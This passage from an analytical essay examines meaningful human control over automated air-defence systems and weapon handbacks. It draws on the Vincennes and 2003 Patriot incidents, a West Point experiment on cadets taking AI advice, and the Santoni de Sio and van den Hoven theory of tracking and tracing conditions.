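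An organisation can therefore choose how much its crews depend on the machine. It is harder to say whether the Navy's choice is safer. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. Ding, however, puts some of the blame on choices made during software development. In either case, crews trained to doubt their equipment can also doubt it when it is right. Under the same Navy manual, sailors had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct IFF reply came, so they could be skeptical of the system only when they had time.

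In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The cadets then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

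In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These rates include trials where the advice was right. A statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The experiment supports the idea that training protects people against bad advice, with some reservations. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, close to chance, while the cadets identified 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. The two groups' responses to advice still differ after the model adjusts for practice scores, but the cadets also had military training, and Kahn and colleagues cannot tell which part of their education helped.

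In the experiment, cadets and the public also rejected correct advice about equally often, in about 45% of trials. That figure is less reliable than it looks because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include those in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. People who were right at the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

Above all, the cadets formed their own view before they saw the machine's classification. In a weapon handback, the system has usually been classifying tracks for hours, and its symbols are already on the screen when the alarm sounds. A designer could copy the cadets' safer order by hiding the system's classification until the operator has entered one. This takes a few seconds, which the operator has in the aircraft case but not in the missile case.

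Igor Cherepinsky, who led work on automated helicopters at Sikorsky, proposes a different remedy in Breaking Defense. He says that designers hand control back when they don't know how to solve a problem, even if the person has no chance of solving it either. In his design the computer never switches off, and it returns only the tasks it has confirmed the person is ready for. Similarly, the battery could keep tracking the aircraft and sending IFF queries while the crew decides. The weak point is recognising readiness, because a camera at a console, like one in a car, could not show whether an operator has understood the situation.

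Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust such systems, training to present difficult cases, and developers to test with users early enough to change the design. He also warns that simulators are weakest for extreme situations, which are the ones in which a crew has to step in. Training that meets his conditions might shorten the 18 seconds the crew in the example needs to understand the situation, but no amount of training will fit 30 seconds of work into 11.

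### Control that does not depend on the last seconds

If the crew cannot decide in time, a person might still control the weapon through earlier decisions. "Meaningful human control" became a common demand in the debate about autonomous weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed one from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a person and a machine together as such a process and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

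The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to keep doing so if those facts or reasons change. A program that gets the right answer for the wrong reason fails this condition. Their example is an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies, but did so by recognising snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures.

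The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Similarly, a driver who is too drunk to react is still to blame for a crash, because the responsibility goes back to the decision to drink and drive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw two conclusions that matter for handbacks. The first is that somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but not in meaningful control. The second is that a system can be under meaningful control without a human decision just before each attack. They disagree with Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, who considers such a decision always necessary. They also doubt that existing military procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand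 the weapon well enough to plan its use.

The 2003 losses show how the conditions apply. In the F/A-18 loss, the tactical director wanted the launchers ready but the battery fired, so the system did not track his reasons. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado knew that the decision was theirs but not how broad the classification rules were. The programmers presumably knew the rules but may not have felt responsible for how a crew would use them. If nobody met both parts of the tracing condition, there was a responsibility gap of the kind Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe.

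Calvert, Mecacci and others later applied the account to automated driving. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes a version that sorts a driver's reasons into moral (such as obeying the rules), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering), so a car can satisfy some reasons and not others. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers overtook on a two-way road with two ways of sharing the steering, and compares what they did with how much control they felt they had. The researchers consider only the driver, but acknowledge that governments, regulators and manufacturers may also have control.

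This approach could provide an inexpensive test for weapons. An examiner could ask each operator what will happen after a given command, such as readying a launcher, and then run the command in a simulator. A wrong prediction would reveal that the operator had lost track of the system's state, before the error put anyone in danger. The F/A-18 case suggests that the test would find such failures.

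The account also has weaknesses. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes tracking and tracing as high-level requirements and notes that designers still lacked general system properties for putting them into practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how reliably a system must respond, so two assessors could judge the same battery differently. Meaningful control also does not prevent wrongdoing, since a commander could knowingly use a controlled weapon for an unlawful attack. And a ministry could name a responsible designer when nobody understands the system. The tracing condition rules this out in principle, but someone has to check what the named person knows.

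For the aircraft, the account is compatible with a handback as long as the crew understands the battery and has the full 40 seconds. For the missile, commanders could instead let the battery fire by itself only at tracks faster than 800 m/s in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, and have it hand slower tracks back early enough for the crew to decide. Under the account, commanders would be in control if they understood what the battery would do under that rule when the radar is wrong. A minimum speed alone might not have filtered out the false track that led to the F/A-18's loss.
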